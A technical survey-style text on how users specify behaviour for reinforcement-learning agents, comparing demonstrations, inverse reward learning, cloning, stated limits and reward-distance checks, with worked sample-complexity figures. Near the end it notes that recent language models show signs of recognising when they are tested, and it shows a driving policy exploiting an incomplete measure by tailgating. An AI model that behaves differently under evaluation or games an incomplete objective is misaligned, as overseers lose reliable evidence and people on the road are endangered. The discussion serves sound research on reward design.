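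People set weights better when they can check them. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned a reward function for a landing task. Some saw a score for how closely their reward's ranking of sample runs matched the desired ranking. Agents trained on this group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without the score. These averages are rough, with standard errors of about 20 percentage points. The group with the score also reported a lower workload. Specialists may need such help too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites evidence that reinforcement learning practitioners struggle to design a reward even for a small test world.

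The same check showed that the highway user counted collisions double. It assumes that the listed features are enough to describe the goal, but it can reveal that they are not. Suppose the user's features cover only lanes, and a careful driver and a nasty one spend exactly the same time in each lane. No weights can rank the careful driver higher, so the list must be missing a feature. The user learns this only if the examples include such a pair.

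A language model can code the reward function from a written specification, as GPT-4o did in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026). In a simulated rescue task, the specifications required the agent to deliver all the supplies of one type before starting on another, and to avoid hazardous zones while carrying anything. In a kitchen task, the agent had to chop ingredients in a given order. The paper compared an ordinary reward with a two-level one, in which one function scores the agent's choice of next subtask, given the previous subtask, and another scores how the agent carries out the chosen subtask.

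Thirty online participants, 15 per task, watched videos of the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed the written text. In the rescue task, agents trained on two-level rewards averaged 4.64 overall and the others 3.46. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

An ordinary reward cannot express the delivery rule because it has no record of what the agent delivered last. It can express the chopping order, but the language model then had to infer from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion. In the two-level format, the model could refer to "chop onion" by name. Good names like this make the user's job easier, but a designer first has to define the subtasks they refer to.

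The raters judged the agents against specifications that the researchers had written. The scores show that the agents followed these specifications, but not that the raters could have written them or would have thought to mention the hazardous zones.

### Finding out what a demonstrator neglected

Someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee may keep the mug upright every time but pass a nearby laptop at a different distance each time. The recordings do not show whether the distance is unimportant or the person was too busy with the mug to control it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* calls such a feature underspecified. Its model of the demonstrator extends maximum entropy IRL by giving each feature an attention level β as well as a weight θ:

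P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σₖ βₖ · θₖ · fₖ)

where fₖ is the trajectory's total for feature k. The recordings depend only on the product of β and θ. A person who cares strongly about the laptop (θ = 2) but pays it little attention (β = 0.5) produces the same spread of paths as one who cares half as much and pays full attention (β = 1). If β is zero, the recordings contain no information about θ, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not help.

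The method first uses a language model to remove features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork. It then looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, which suggests neglect because people tend to hold steady whatever they are attending to. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who care about each feature and demonstrators who ignore it, and measure the spread in both groups. For example, if neglect and attention seemed equally likely beforehand, and the observed spread in laptop distance is three times as likely under neglect, the probability that the demonstrator ignored the laptop is now 75%.

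The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. It learns about that feature mainly from the new demonstrations and about the others mainly from the old ones.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for more demonstrations without giving a reason, showed the path it would currently take before asking, or named the feature it was unsure about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. The score for each learned reward was the quality of the paths it selected, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best test paths. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no reason and by 0.016 when it showed its path. People who watched the path often misjudged which feature was the problem.

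The gain is small and depends on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers gave old and new demonstrations equal weight for every feature, the score fell by 0.017 even though the robot had named the feature. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature seems to have helped mainly by identifying which part of each new demonstration the robot should rely on.

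Guidance did not noticeably reduce the workload, which averaged between 25.6 and 28.3 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire in all three conditions. Five people preferred to hear the feature named, five preferred to see the path and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so only the simulations tested whether it could identify the right one.

### Choosing instead of demonstrating

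Asking for another demonstration makes the user repeat a task they have already struggled with. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the user two paths and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features the user controlled well, discards what it inferred about the features the user neglected, and looks for pairs of paths from which it can learn the most about the neglected features.

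Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two neglected features, under four conditions that varied whether the robot corrected its starting beliefs in this way and whether it named the neglected feature. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and naming the feature also reduced the workload.

Merker and colleagues compared these participants' workload with that of the 12 people in the earlier study who had guided the arm by hand. In both cases, the robot had named the feature. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing between paths and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that was not statistically significant. With physical demand excluded, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing clearly took less physical effort, but the results do not show that it took less mental effort.

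The comparison does not show which group taught the robot more. It also depends on a simulator, because the questions include bad paths that a real arm could not safely follow.

In simulations with one neglected feature, naming it and concentrating on it helped for the first few questions, but after that the learned reward got worse. Answers about the laptop alone do not show how far to tilt the mug to avoid the laptop. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

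### Saying which features matter and showing how much

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) proposes that people use language to say which features matter and demonstrations to show how much. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names an object and implies a reason, whereas a user could curve a path away from the laptop to avoid any of several things. It is harder to say how much a feature matters, but a demonstrated path shows how long a detour the user will accept.

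The paper's system, FLEX, uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features. Given the sentence about the laptop, it adds the distance to the laptop, broadens this to all electronic devices, and removes the distance to a wooden bowl. IRL then sets the weights from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* also uses sentences, but only to mark which features to ignore.

In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX's learned rewards scored at least 0.91 out of 1, while a method that could only add features scored as little as 0.59. Twelve people then used FLEX and two other methods, typing five corrections with each. Before each correction, they saw the robot's path beside the path it should have taken. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance, for understanding their intent and for avoiding unintended consequences.

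These experiments took the division between language and demonstrations as a premise and did not test it, since nobody had to convey the features by demonstration alone or the weights in words. Experts gave the real-robot demonstrations, while other people typed the corrections. FLEX also ignores words about amount, so "stay even further away from the laptop" would not change a weight. It relies on the language model's common sense, which works well for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or unusual ones.

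Research on how people teach each other gives the premise some support. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired 416 participants for a game in which a learner collects coloured shapes, some of which add a point while others subtract one. The teacher knew the values and could either send messages or play the level while the learner watched. A simple rule might be that blue shapes are good, and a harder one that solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones are good. Messages conveyed the rules better than demonstrations did, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. People who learned from demonstrations tended to infer a rule simpler than the true one.

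The advantage of language disappeared when teacher and learner did not see the same things. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, an earlier version of the game with 164 pairs, some teachers could see what each object was worth but not its colour or shape. These were the learners' average scores:

| | Messages | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher saw colours and shapes | 100 | 98 |
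| Teacher saw only values | 59 | 105 |

Learners with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who saw only the values barely helped. The 2023 study found the same pattern with another 568 people. Most of its demonstrators played as well as they could, which does not require knowing what the learner sees.

A user who describes behaviour to a robot is like the teacher who sends messages. If the robot has no feature that corresponds to the user's words, a demonstration may convey more than a sentence. But the learners in these games were people, and an algorithm may learn less from a demonstration than they did.

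For some qualities, the user may need to label only the extremes. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot on 30 demonstrations of wiping a table at five different pressures, but labelled only the firmest and gentlest. A network learned to place the demonstrations along a line, spaced in proportion to the differences between the recorded runs. A language model then picked a point on the line for each request. The robot matched the requested pressures about as closely as a policy trained with labels for all five, and more closely than policies trained with fewer labels. However, another language model wrote the test requests, and a single line cannot represent a request such as "firmly but slowly".

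### Forgotten features and unclear ones

If a user's highway measure omits following distance, a policy that tailgates can get exactly the same values as a careful one. Comparing more drives on that measure will not reveal the problem, because every value is correct.

Recordings of a careful driver show the distance kept from the car ahead, but they also show a preference for the middle lane and some late lane changes. It is unclear from the recordings which of these patterns the user wanted the agent to learn. A policy cloned from the recordings copies all of them, and IRL may pick the wrong one to explain the driving.

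An unclear feature is usually easier to fix than a forgotten one. It can leave evidence in the recordings, such as an unusually wide spread, and the user can often clear it up by answering a few questions. A forgotten feature leaves no evidence in the measure, so somebody has to watch the agent and notice the problem. Users should therefore see the resulting behaviour before they settle on a measure, as Wilde and colleagues' participants did with the routes.

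This advantage of demonstrations is smaller for IRL with a hand-picked list of features. The robot could ask about the laptop only because the researchers put the distance to the laptop on its list. If they had left it off, the robot could not have detected the neglect, and the learned reward would have left out the laptop just as a user-defined measure would. Cloning avoids this problem because it doesn't need a list of features.

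How much a forgotten feature matters also depends on what determines the rest of the behaviour. In Zhan and colleagues' method, the demonstrations do, so if the user forgets to specify following distance, the agent would probably stay close to the demonstrators' distance. With stated limits and a simple task reward, nothing keeps the agent from tailgating if that helps it reach the goal.

The evidence favours asking users what matters and which of two results is better, then inferring the weights from their choices or demonstrations. The designer should choose technical settings, such as the amount of smoothing in a Wasserstein distance. Both should contribute to the list of features, because the user knows what is important and the designer knows what the sensors can detect. A language model can suggest features that both forgot, but it is least likely to suggest one that matters only to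 a particular user.

None of these studies had the same people specify the same task by demonstrating it, listing features for IRL, defining a distance and setting limits. Merker and colleagues' comparison of workload comes closest, but it used separate groups and compared two ways of inferring a reward.

The studies also give little evidence of how often people forget a feature, because the researchers usually told participants what to care about. In both experiments with the coffee mug, participants heard the same four goals at the start: don't tip the mug, carry it low over the table, and avoid both the laptop and any people. FLEX's users could see the correct path, and Qian and colleagues' raters had the specification in front of them. Wilde and colleagues' participants wrote their own rules, but the study measured how those rules affected the robot's journeys, not what the participants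 had left out. To measure forgetting, researchers would have to let people specify a task unprompted, then score the agent on everything those people turn out to care about when they see it act.

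## How much data each route needs

Researchers often call a method "sample-efficient" without saying what a sample is. It can be a demonstration, which takes somebody's time and skill. It can be a practice run in the environment, which takes computing time if there is a simulator and may be slow or dangerous if there isn't. Or it can be a judgement from the user, such as which of two routes is better. Methods that need less of one kind often need more of another, so each kind should be counted separately.

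### Demonstrations for matching averages

Abbeel and Ng's method uses demonstrations only to estimate the demonstrator's average total for each feature. They use Hoeffding's inequality to work out how many demonstrations it needs. If m independent measurements each lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from the true average by more than τ is at most 2 · exp(−2τ²m).

All k features have to be accurate at once, which multiplies the chance of failure by up to k. Abbeel and Ng allow half of the permitted loss ε for these errors and keep the other half for the gap that remains when the algorithm stops. Once they scale the discounted totals to lie between 0 and 1, each average may be off by at most τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k). If the overall chance of failure may be at most δ, the number of demonstrations has to satisfy

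m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

If γ is 0.9, the discounted total reward is at most 10, so ε = 1 permits a loss of a tenth of that maximum. With ten features and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 2,000 × 5.99, or about 12,000 demonstrations. With five features, it gives 1,000 × 5.30, or about 5,300. Halving the permitted loss quadruples both numbers.

Yet Abbeel and Ng taught each highway style with fifteen features and a single two-minute drive. The formula requires far more data because it has to cover every possible demonstrator, including one who spends some drives entirely in the right lane and others entirely outside it. With ten features, it requires each average to be accurate to within 1.6 percentage points. If a driver's share of time in the right lane typically varies by five points from one drive to the next, the average of ten drives is about that accurate.

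Abbeel and Ng tested how many demonstrations were needed in a gridworld of 128 by 128 squares. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The squares formed 64 regions, each with its own feature, and about one region in ten carried a reward. The demonstrator followed the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. In practice, the algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few. It needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng gave it the locations of the rewards but not their sizes. A user who can rule out irrelevant features can therefore provide fewer demonstrations.

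A simple copier needed far more demonstrations. It repeated the demonstrator's action in any square where it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere, so it had to learn what to do in each of the 16,384 squares separately. Two other copiers used one rule for each region. They did better than the simple copier at first but never reached the demonstrator's level, because one rule per region was too crude.

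The comparison somewhat favours IRL. The algorithm could use an exact planner that already knew how the grid worked, so the experiment did not count practice runs. IRL was also scored on the best policy in the algorithm's list, which can be identified only by knowing the true reward or inspecting the candidates. And none of the copiers could generalise as a modern neural network does.

### Demonstrations for cloning

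A clone has to learn what to do in each situation, so the number of situations matters more than the number of features. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analysed the case in which the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation at the same step. With |S| situations and N demonstrations, the chance that a given step leads somewhere the recordings don't cover is roughly |S|/N at most. Over H steps, the chance of this happening at least once is about H times as large, and the clone may then lose the reward for the whole run. The expected loss is therefore at most of the order of

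|S| · H² / N

With 100 situations and runs of 20 steps, this comes to 40,000/N, ignoring constants, where N is the number of demonstrations. Keeping the loss to 2 of the 20 available points would take about 20,000 demonstrations.

No method can improve on this order of magnitude in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator during training. The learner has no information about the right action in a situation that never came up, or about where any action would lead. Rajaraman and colleagues show that knowing how the environment responds helps. Their second algorithm copies the demonstrator wherever it has a recording. Elsewhere, it picks actions that keep the overall pattern of visits close to the recorded one, which amounts to adding a behaviour measure to a clone. In the example, this cuts the requirement from 20,000 demonstrations to about 4,500.

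These counts treat every situation at every step as a separate lesson. A neural network usually applies the same weights throughout a run, so what it learns at one step carries over to others. Foster and colleagues count the policies the network could represent instead. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is one of |Π| candidates and never randomises, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, a clone trained with the logarithmic loss on n demonstrations then loses at most

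8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the run does not appear in the bound. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, 1,400 demonstrations keep the loss to a tenth of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. With a million times as many candidates, the number of demonstrations rises only to about 2,500.

This holds even though errors compound, because the proof compares whole runs. A run counts as wrong if the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point, and a wrong run can lose at most R. A candidate policy that departs somewhere in 10% of runs will probably contradict one of the first few dozen recordings, however long they are, and training can then rule it out.

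Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the length of runs for a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, scaling rewards so that different lengths were comparable. As the runs got longer, the clone's shortfall stayed the same for the robot and shrank slightly in the game. Length also made little difference in simplified text-generation experiments, though those results were less clear.

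The result saves a human demonstrator less work than it seems to, because n counts whole runs, and each run of a task ten times as long takes ten times as long to demonstrate. The loss also grows with the length of the run if the total reward does. If the policy can follow a separate rule at every step, the logarithm also grows with length, which brings back the H² of Rajaraman and colleagues.

Cloning also needs more data when the demonstrator's choices vary. If a driver always reacts the same way in a situation, one demonstration of it shows the right action. If the driver sometimes changes lanes and sometimes brakes, the clone has to estimate how often each happens. Its loss then generally falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The amount of extra data needed depends on how much the choice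 affects the reward, and is close to zero when the driver chooses at random between two equally good lanes.

### A faster rate for inverse reinforcement learning

Since Abbeel and Ng's formula contains 1/ε², the error in their method also falls as 1/√m. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a faster rate for IRL with a bonus for randomness, as in maximum entropy IRL. They measure the KL divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over whole runs and the learner's. If some reward in the chosen class explains the demonstrator exactly, this divergence falls as 1/n, whereas earlier analyses of IRL had found only 1/√n.

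The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features and that any change in the weights would change the agent's behaviour. It also assumes that the algorithm can find the best policy for any weights, so the algorithm has to know the environment or practise in it. The number of demonstrations must exceed a threshold that depends on the problem. The true reward can be outside the chosen class, but then the learner approaches the closest policy that the class allows, and more demonstrations will not close the remaining gap.

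The squared error in the weights also falls at the faster rate, so the error itself still falls as 1/√n. The loss in reward may fall no faster than that, because the bonus makes the policies random. For a random demonstrator, the bound of Foster and colleagues gives a loss of order 1/√n when the divergence is of order 1/n.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show when IRL and maximum likelihood give the same answer. Maximum likelihood is what cloning does. Here it chooses only among policies that are optimal for some reward in the class. For any such reward and any recorded run,

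β · Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = total reward − J\* − luck

where β is the weight on the randomness bonus and J\* is the best achievable average of reward plus bonus. "Luck" is how much better the situations in the run turned out than the actions led one to expect. Maximum likelihood looks for the reward that makes the left-hand side largest on average. IRL does the same for the total reward minus J\*, without the luck term.

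Both methods pick the same reward from the same recordings if the environment has no randomness. They also agree with unlimited data, because good and bad luck cancel out. They can differ when a few drives happen to meet unusually light traffic, because IRL is fitted to match feature totals that depend on the traffic as well as the driver's choices. Text generation from a given prompt has no such outside randomness.

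Where chance affects outcomes, maximum likelihood may need fewer demonstrations, but its training problem, unlike the IRL version, can have false optima that stop a search early. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can need as little data as possible and still be practical to compute.

### Practice in place of demonstrations

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, count demonstrations and practice runs separately. They find that demonstrations help the learner estimate the reward, while practice teaches it how the environment responds. For cloning, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. For their adversarial method, it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, which may be much smaller than the number of policies.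 That method also needs practice runs, and their number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models of the environment.

MB-TAIL, one of the earlier methods in the comparison, shows roughly how much of one kind of data can replace another. The table uses the earlier example of 100 situations, 20 steps and a permitted loss of a tenth, and adds five possible actions. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

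| Method | Demonstrations | Practice runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20,000 | 0 |
| Copying and matching visits in a known environment | 4,500 | 0 |
| MB-TAIL, which learns the environment by practising | 4,500 | 100,000,000 |

Worst-case guarantees like these overstate how much data training needs, probably by a different factor in each column. But practical methods make the same kind of trade. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, report that recent methods work with 5 to 20 demonstrated episodes, and that one learned from part of a single Atari game. Their own method rewards the agent for trying situations it knows little about and for departing from the demonstrations in ways it cannot yet predict. They acknowledge that curiosity can lead an agent towards something the demonstrations do not imply. The designer has then made up for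 missing demonstrations with a preference for novelty, which the user may not share.

When a user states limits on behaviour, the agent needs no demonstrations and learns by practice instead. Roy and colleagues trained their game character for 10 million steps on the small map. At the highway simulator's ten steps a second, that would be about 278 hours of driving, compared with two minutes for one of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations. That much practice is practical in a game engine but would be out of the question on a real road, so a user without a simulator might prefer to record a great deal of driving and clone it.

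### The user's judgements

Judgements are usually the smallest of the three numbers, but they take up the user's own time. Guan and colleagues' method needed about four requests per lane change instead of 162 choices between clips, although somebody first had to put about 200 clips in order. That is more work than the 162 choices for a single passenger, but only about two clips each if shared among 100.

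IRL can also require a person to judge policies after training. After Abbeel and Ng's 30 rounds, a person had about 30 policies to choose from for each driving style. They point out that a slight extension of the method shortens the list to at most one more than the number of features, which is 16 policies for the highway task. Watching each for two minutes would still take 32 minutes, far longer than recording the demonstration. Letting the algorithm mix the policies avoids this work.

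### Estimating a distance from recorded runs

When a demonstrator serves as the reference for a behaviour measure, the algorithm has to estimate a distance from a limited number of runs. If the measure compares only averages, the error in each average falls as 1/√n, however many features there are. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions, and this can be far more expensive. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, discuss how quickly the recorded runs come to resemble the distribution they were drawn from. If the summaries vary in d dimensions, and d is at least three, the Wasserstein distance between the two falls only as

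n^(−1/d)

The highway table has six columns, but the values for the five positions always add up to 100, so its rows vary in at most five dimensions. If we ignore constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 runs, and halving the error takes 32 times as many. With fifteen dimensions, reaching an error of 0.1 would take 10¹⁵ runs.

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains the rate by counting how many points it takes to cover a space. Ten evenly spaced recordings can leave no point on a line of length 1 more than 0.05 away from a recording. The same spacing in five dimensions takes 10⁵ recordings. With fewer, some of the demonstrator's ordinary behaviour lies far from every recording, and the Wasserstein distance includes how far the recorded runs must be moved to reach it. An agent that drove exactly like the demonstrator would therefore still appear to differ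 from the demonstrator. Choosing the recordings more cleverly doesn't remove the problem, because the limit applies to any set of n points.

The dual form, which *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) derives for ordinary distance, also shows this. In many dimensions, it allows so many test functions that one of them can usually separate two samples by chance. A critic that can detect more kinds of difference therefore needs more data to tell real differences from accidental ones.

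Zhao and colleagues note that restricting the critic to a different class of functions turns the Wasserstein distance into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares averages of many smooth functions. For closely related distances, *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in $W^{-{\alpha}, p}$* (2025) proves that the error from n samples falls as 1/√n in any dimension, although the constant factor still depends on the dimension.

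Pacchiano and colleagues use a smoothed Wasserstein distance, and smoothing has a similar effect. According to *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018), a corrected version of the smoothed distance approaches the exact Wasserstein distance as smoothing shrinks to zero and MMD as smoothing grows without limit. Its error also falls as 1/√n, but with a constant that grows as the smoothing shrinks. More smoothing therefore reduces the data needed, but the quantity measured is further from the distance the user defined.

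The user can reduce the data needed much more by choosing a shorter summary. In the wall task of Pacchiano and colleagues, the point agent's final state is two numbers, while the list of every position in a 50-step run is about 100. Estimation error may partly explain why the agent got around the wall when the summary was the final state but not when it was the full list. Summaries that can take only a few values, such as whether a collision happened, also avoid the slow rate. So does a single written target, because the distance to it is only an average.

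None of these rates gives the number of runs that training needs. The agent can improve with a poor estimate of the distance as long as the estimate makes the right runs more likely. The agent can also generate as many runs as the simulator allows, and Pacchiano and colleagues' method collects new ones for every update. It is harder to get more runs from the demonstrator, so a long summary is most likely to cause trouble there.

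### The shortest description of the behaviour

Osa and colleagues advise choosing between cloning and IRL according to which describes the behaviour more simply. Cloning suits behaviour that follows directly from what the agent sees, while IRL suits behaviour that involves planning far ahead. Later theory supports this advice, since the number of demonstrations needed grows with the size of the set of candidate policies or rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that this number depends on the number of features in the same way for IRL and for cloning with a comparably simple policy. They prefer IRL when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning when the reverse is true.

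Cloning suits keeping a car in its lane, because the steering depends mostly on the car's distance from the centre and its direction, so a policy with two parameters may be enough. IRL suits the gridworld, where about six rewarded regions account for the actions in 16,384 squares. A stated measure suits the game character that had to face a landmark and stay out of lava, since a few percentages and a simple task reward described everything the designer had asked for. A natural walk will probably still be easiest to describe with recordings.

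The rule works only if the short description is also correct. A reward with two features takes few demonstrations to learn, but if the driver also cared about a third, more recordings will only make the two weights more precise. The rule also ignores how much practice the agent needs. Without a simulator, a robot may be easier to train by cloning, even when its reward is simpler to describe than its behaviour.

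Demonstrations can save data even when the reward is known. Osa and colleagues explain that a demonstrator reduces the need for exploration, and cite a theoretical result that the saving in samples can be exponential. Suppose a task takes ten steps with five possible actions at each, and only one sequence earns any reward. There are 9,765,625 sequences to try, and a single demonstration shows the right one. A user who has defined a measure of behaviour can therefore reduce the practice an agent needs by first training it to roughly imitate a demonstrator.

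## Whether the match holds in new situations and under optimisation

Suppose a user wants a car to prefer the right lane to the middle lane, and the middle lane to the verge, but the car has learned a reward that ranks the verge above the middle lane. Nobody would notice on an open road, because both rankings keep the car in the right lane. When roadworks close that lane, the car drives onto the verge.

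*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses an example of this form to criticise the usual check on a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and look at the policy's runs, or rollouts. Rollouts show what the reward leads to only in the environment tested. A car may also drive badly because the reward is wrong or because the algorithm failed to optimise a good one, and rollouts alone don't show which.

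### Comparing rewards instead of runs

Gleave and colleagues compare the learned reward with the true one directly, without training a policy. They call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by removing differences that cannot affect the best policy, such as bonuses that cancel out over a whole drive. To do this, it adjusts the reward for each step using the average reward of random steps from the situations where that step starts and ends. It then takes a sample of steps and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards:

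distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards differ only in scale, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward, its shortfall on the true reward is at most a constant times the distance between the two rewards. The constant is larger when the true reward is large, when the agent plans far ahead, or when the best policies take some steps much more often than those steps occur in the sample. The bound also holds in environments that nobody has tested, as long as the sample covers the steps that matter there.

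Gleave and colleagues tested the idea in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways, then trained new agents on each reward, both in that maze and in a second one with the wall in a different place. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Score, first maze | Score, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
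| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Examples labelled with their reward | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons between runs | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, reward based on states | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, reward based on states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The two rewards in the last rows came from adversarial IRL, which trains a policy alongside the reward. The policies trained this way scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the first maze, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But new agents trained on the finished rewards failed in the same maze. The original policies' success was therefore weak evidence that the rewards were right.

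EPIC can also miss important differences between rewards. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matches the true one everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 when measured on the demonstrator's steps, because the demonstrator never went near the spot, but 0.40 when measured on a mixture of random and demonstrated steps. Agents trained on this reward scored about −30.

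In *STARC*, which Gleave co-wrote, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that EPIC's guarantee limits the loss relative to the size of the rewards, when the useful comparison is with the gap between the best and worst policies. If every policy earns between 100 and 101, a loss of 0.9 is nearly the largest possible, but it looks small next to the rewards. With their own family of distances, a small distance guarantees a small loss by this stricter standard, even for policies that training has only partly optimised. Over 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The improvement comes from using information about how the environment responds to actions, so a user who wants to check a reward for a new road needs at least a simulator of that road.

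Neither method helps much when nobody can write down the true reward, which is usually why people learn one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in those that agree.

A behaviour measure summarises runs, so the case against rollouts also applies to it. A policy at distance zero from the nice driver on today's road may behave differently from that driver in new road conditions. The user can add probe states for situations they foresee. Recent language models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes behaviour in tests weaker evidence of behaviour in use.

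The written instruction may transfer to new situations better than the behaviour it produced. "No collisions" means the same thing on a four-lane road, so an agent can train there on the same limit without anybody having to infer its purpose. But "60% of the time in the right lane" may no longer be what the user wants on that road.

### Choosing among rewards that fit

When an agent that infers its reward meets the roadworks, it has to act on ambiguous demonstrations. If the recorded driver never left the right lane, the recordings fit both rewards that rank the middle lane second and rewards that rank the verge second.

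Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three ways to choose when more than one reward fits. An algorithm can pick any fitting reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. It can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all the fitting rewards, but this may be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Or it can minimise the average loss across those rewards, as Lazzati and Metelli do.

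A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average of those functions. The agent can therefore plan with that average alone, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. The centroid depends on which rewards are included, and they show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They therefore choose a set of rewards that treats all policies equally.

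If the demonstrator always takes the best action, the centroid, up to scale, gives the demonstrated action a reward of 1 and every other action 0 in each situation the demonstrator visited. In situations the demonstrator never visited, the algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

The car has five possible actions on the highway, so any action in an unfamiliar situation earns 0.2. Suppose it can pass the roadworks by spending three steps in the middle lane, or two steps on the verge and one back in the right lane. The first route earns 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the second earns 2 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.4, so the car takes the verge. The rewards that favour the middle lane and those that favour the verge have cancelled out, leaving only a preference for getting back to a familiar situation and doing what the driver did there.

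Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They moved the agent to a grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse, so "left" moved it right. The centroid policy largely replayed the demonstrated actions, much like a policy designed to imitate the demonstrator's occupancy measure. If the demonstrator had pressed "right" to reach something on the right, replaying that action would take the agent away from it.

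If a demonstrator chooses at random in the way maximum entropy IRL assumes, the centroid reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator would take it. Behavioural cloning could learn the same probabilities. The centroid reward lets the agent use them to plan ahead, but it can't show why the demonstrator chose those actions, and learning why was the main attraction of inferring a reward.

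Zhou and Li, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer a version of the worst-case approach. They keep every reward under which the demonstrator does well, even if not perfectly, and train one policy to do reasonably well on all of them. Suppose two rewards fit the recordings, and the best possible score on each is 10. Policy A scores 10 and 5, and policy B scores 7 on both. A has the higher average, but the method picks B because B is only 3 points below the best score on each reward, while A is 5 below on the second. The method did better than standard imitation methods on hard tasks with few demonstrations and in changed environments. Zhou and Li expect the conditions for their guarantees to hold more easily when a task has a clear success or failure, such as reaching one place while avoiding another, than when it involves a less clear-cut preference, such as for one lane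 over another.

### Optimising an incomplete measure

A measure can also fail even if the environment stays the same, because training selects whatever behaviour scores well on it. Suppose three policies match the nice driver exactly on the six columns of the highway table. The user has added a task reward of 1 for each car overtaken, and nobody measures the gap to the car in front.

| Policy | Difference from the nice driver | Cars overtaken per drive | Smallest gap |
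|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 40 m |
| B | 0 | 24 | 20 m |
| C | 0 | 30 | 8 m |

Training picks C. At 25 metres per second, a gap of 8 metres gives the car about a third of a second to react. C has no collisions in simulation if the simulated traffic never brakes suddenly, but it would be dangerous on a real road. Without the task reward, the three policies would be tied and training would not favour A.

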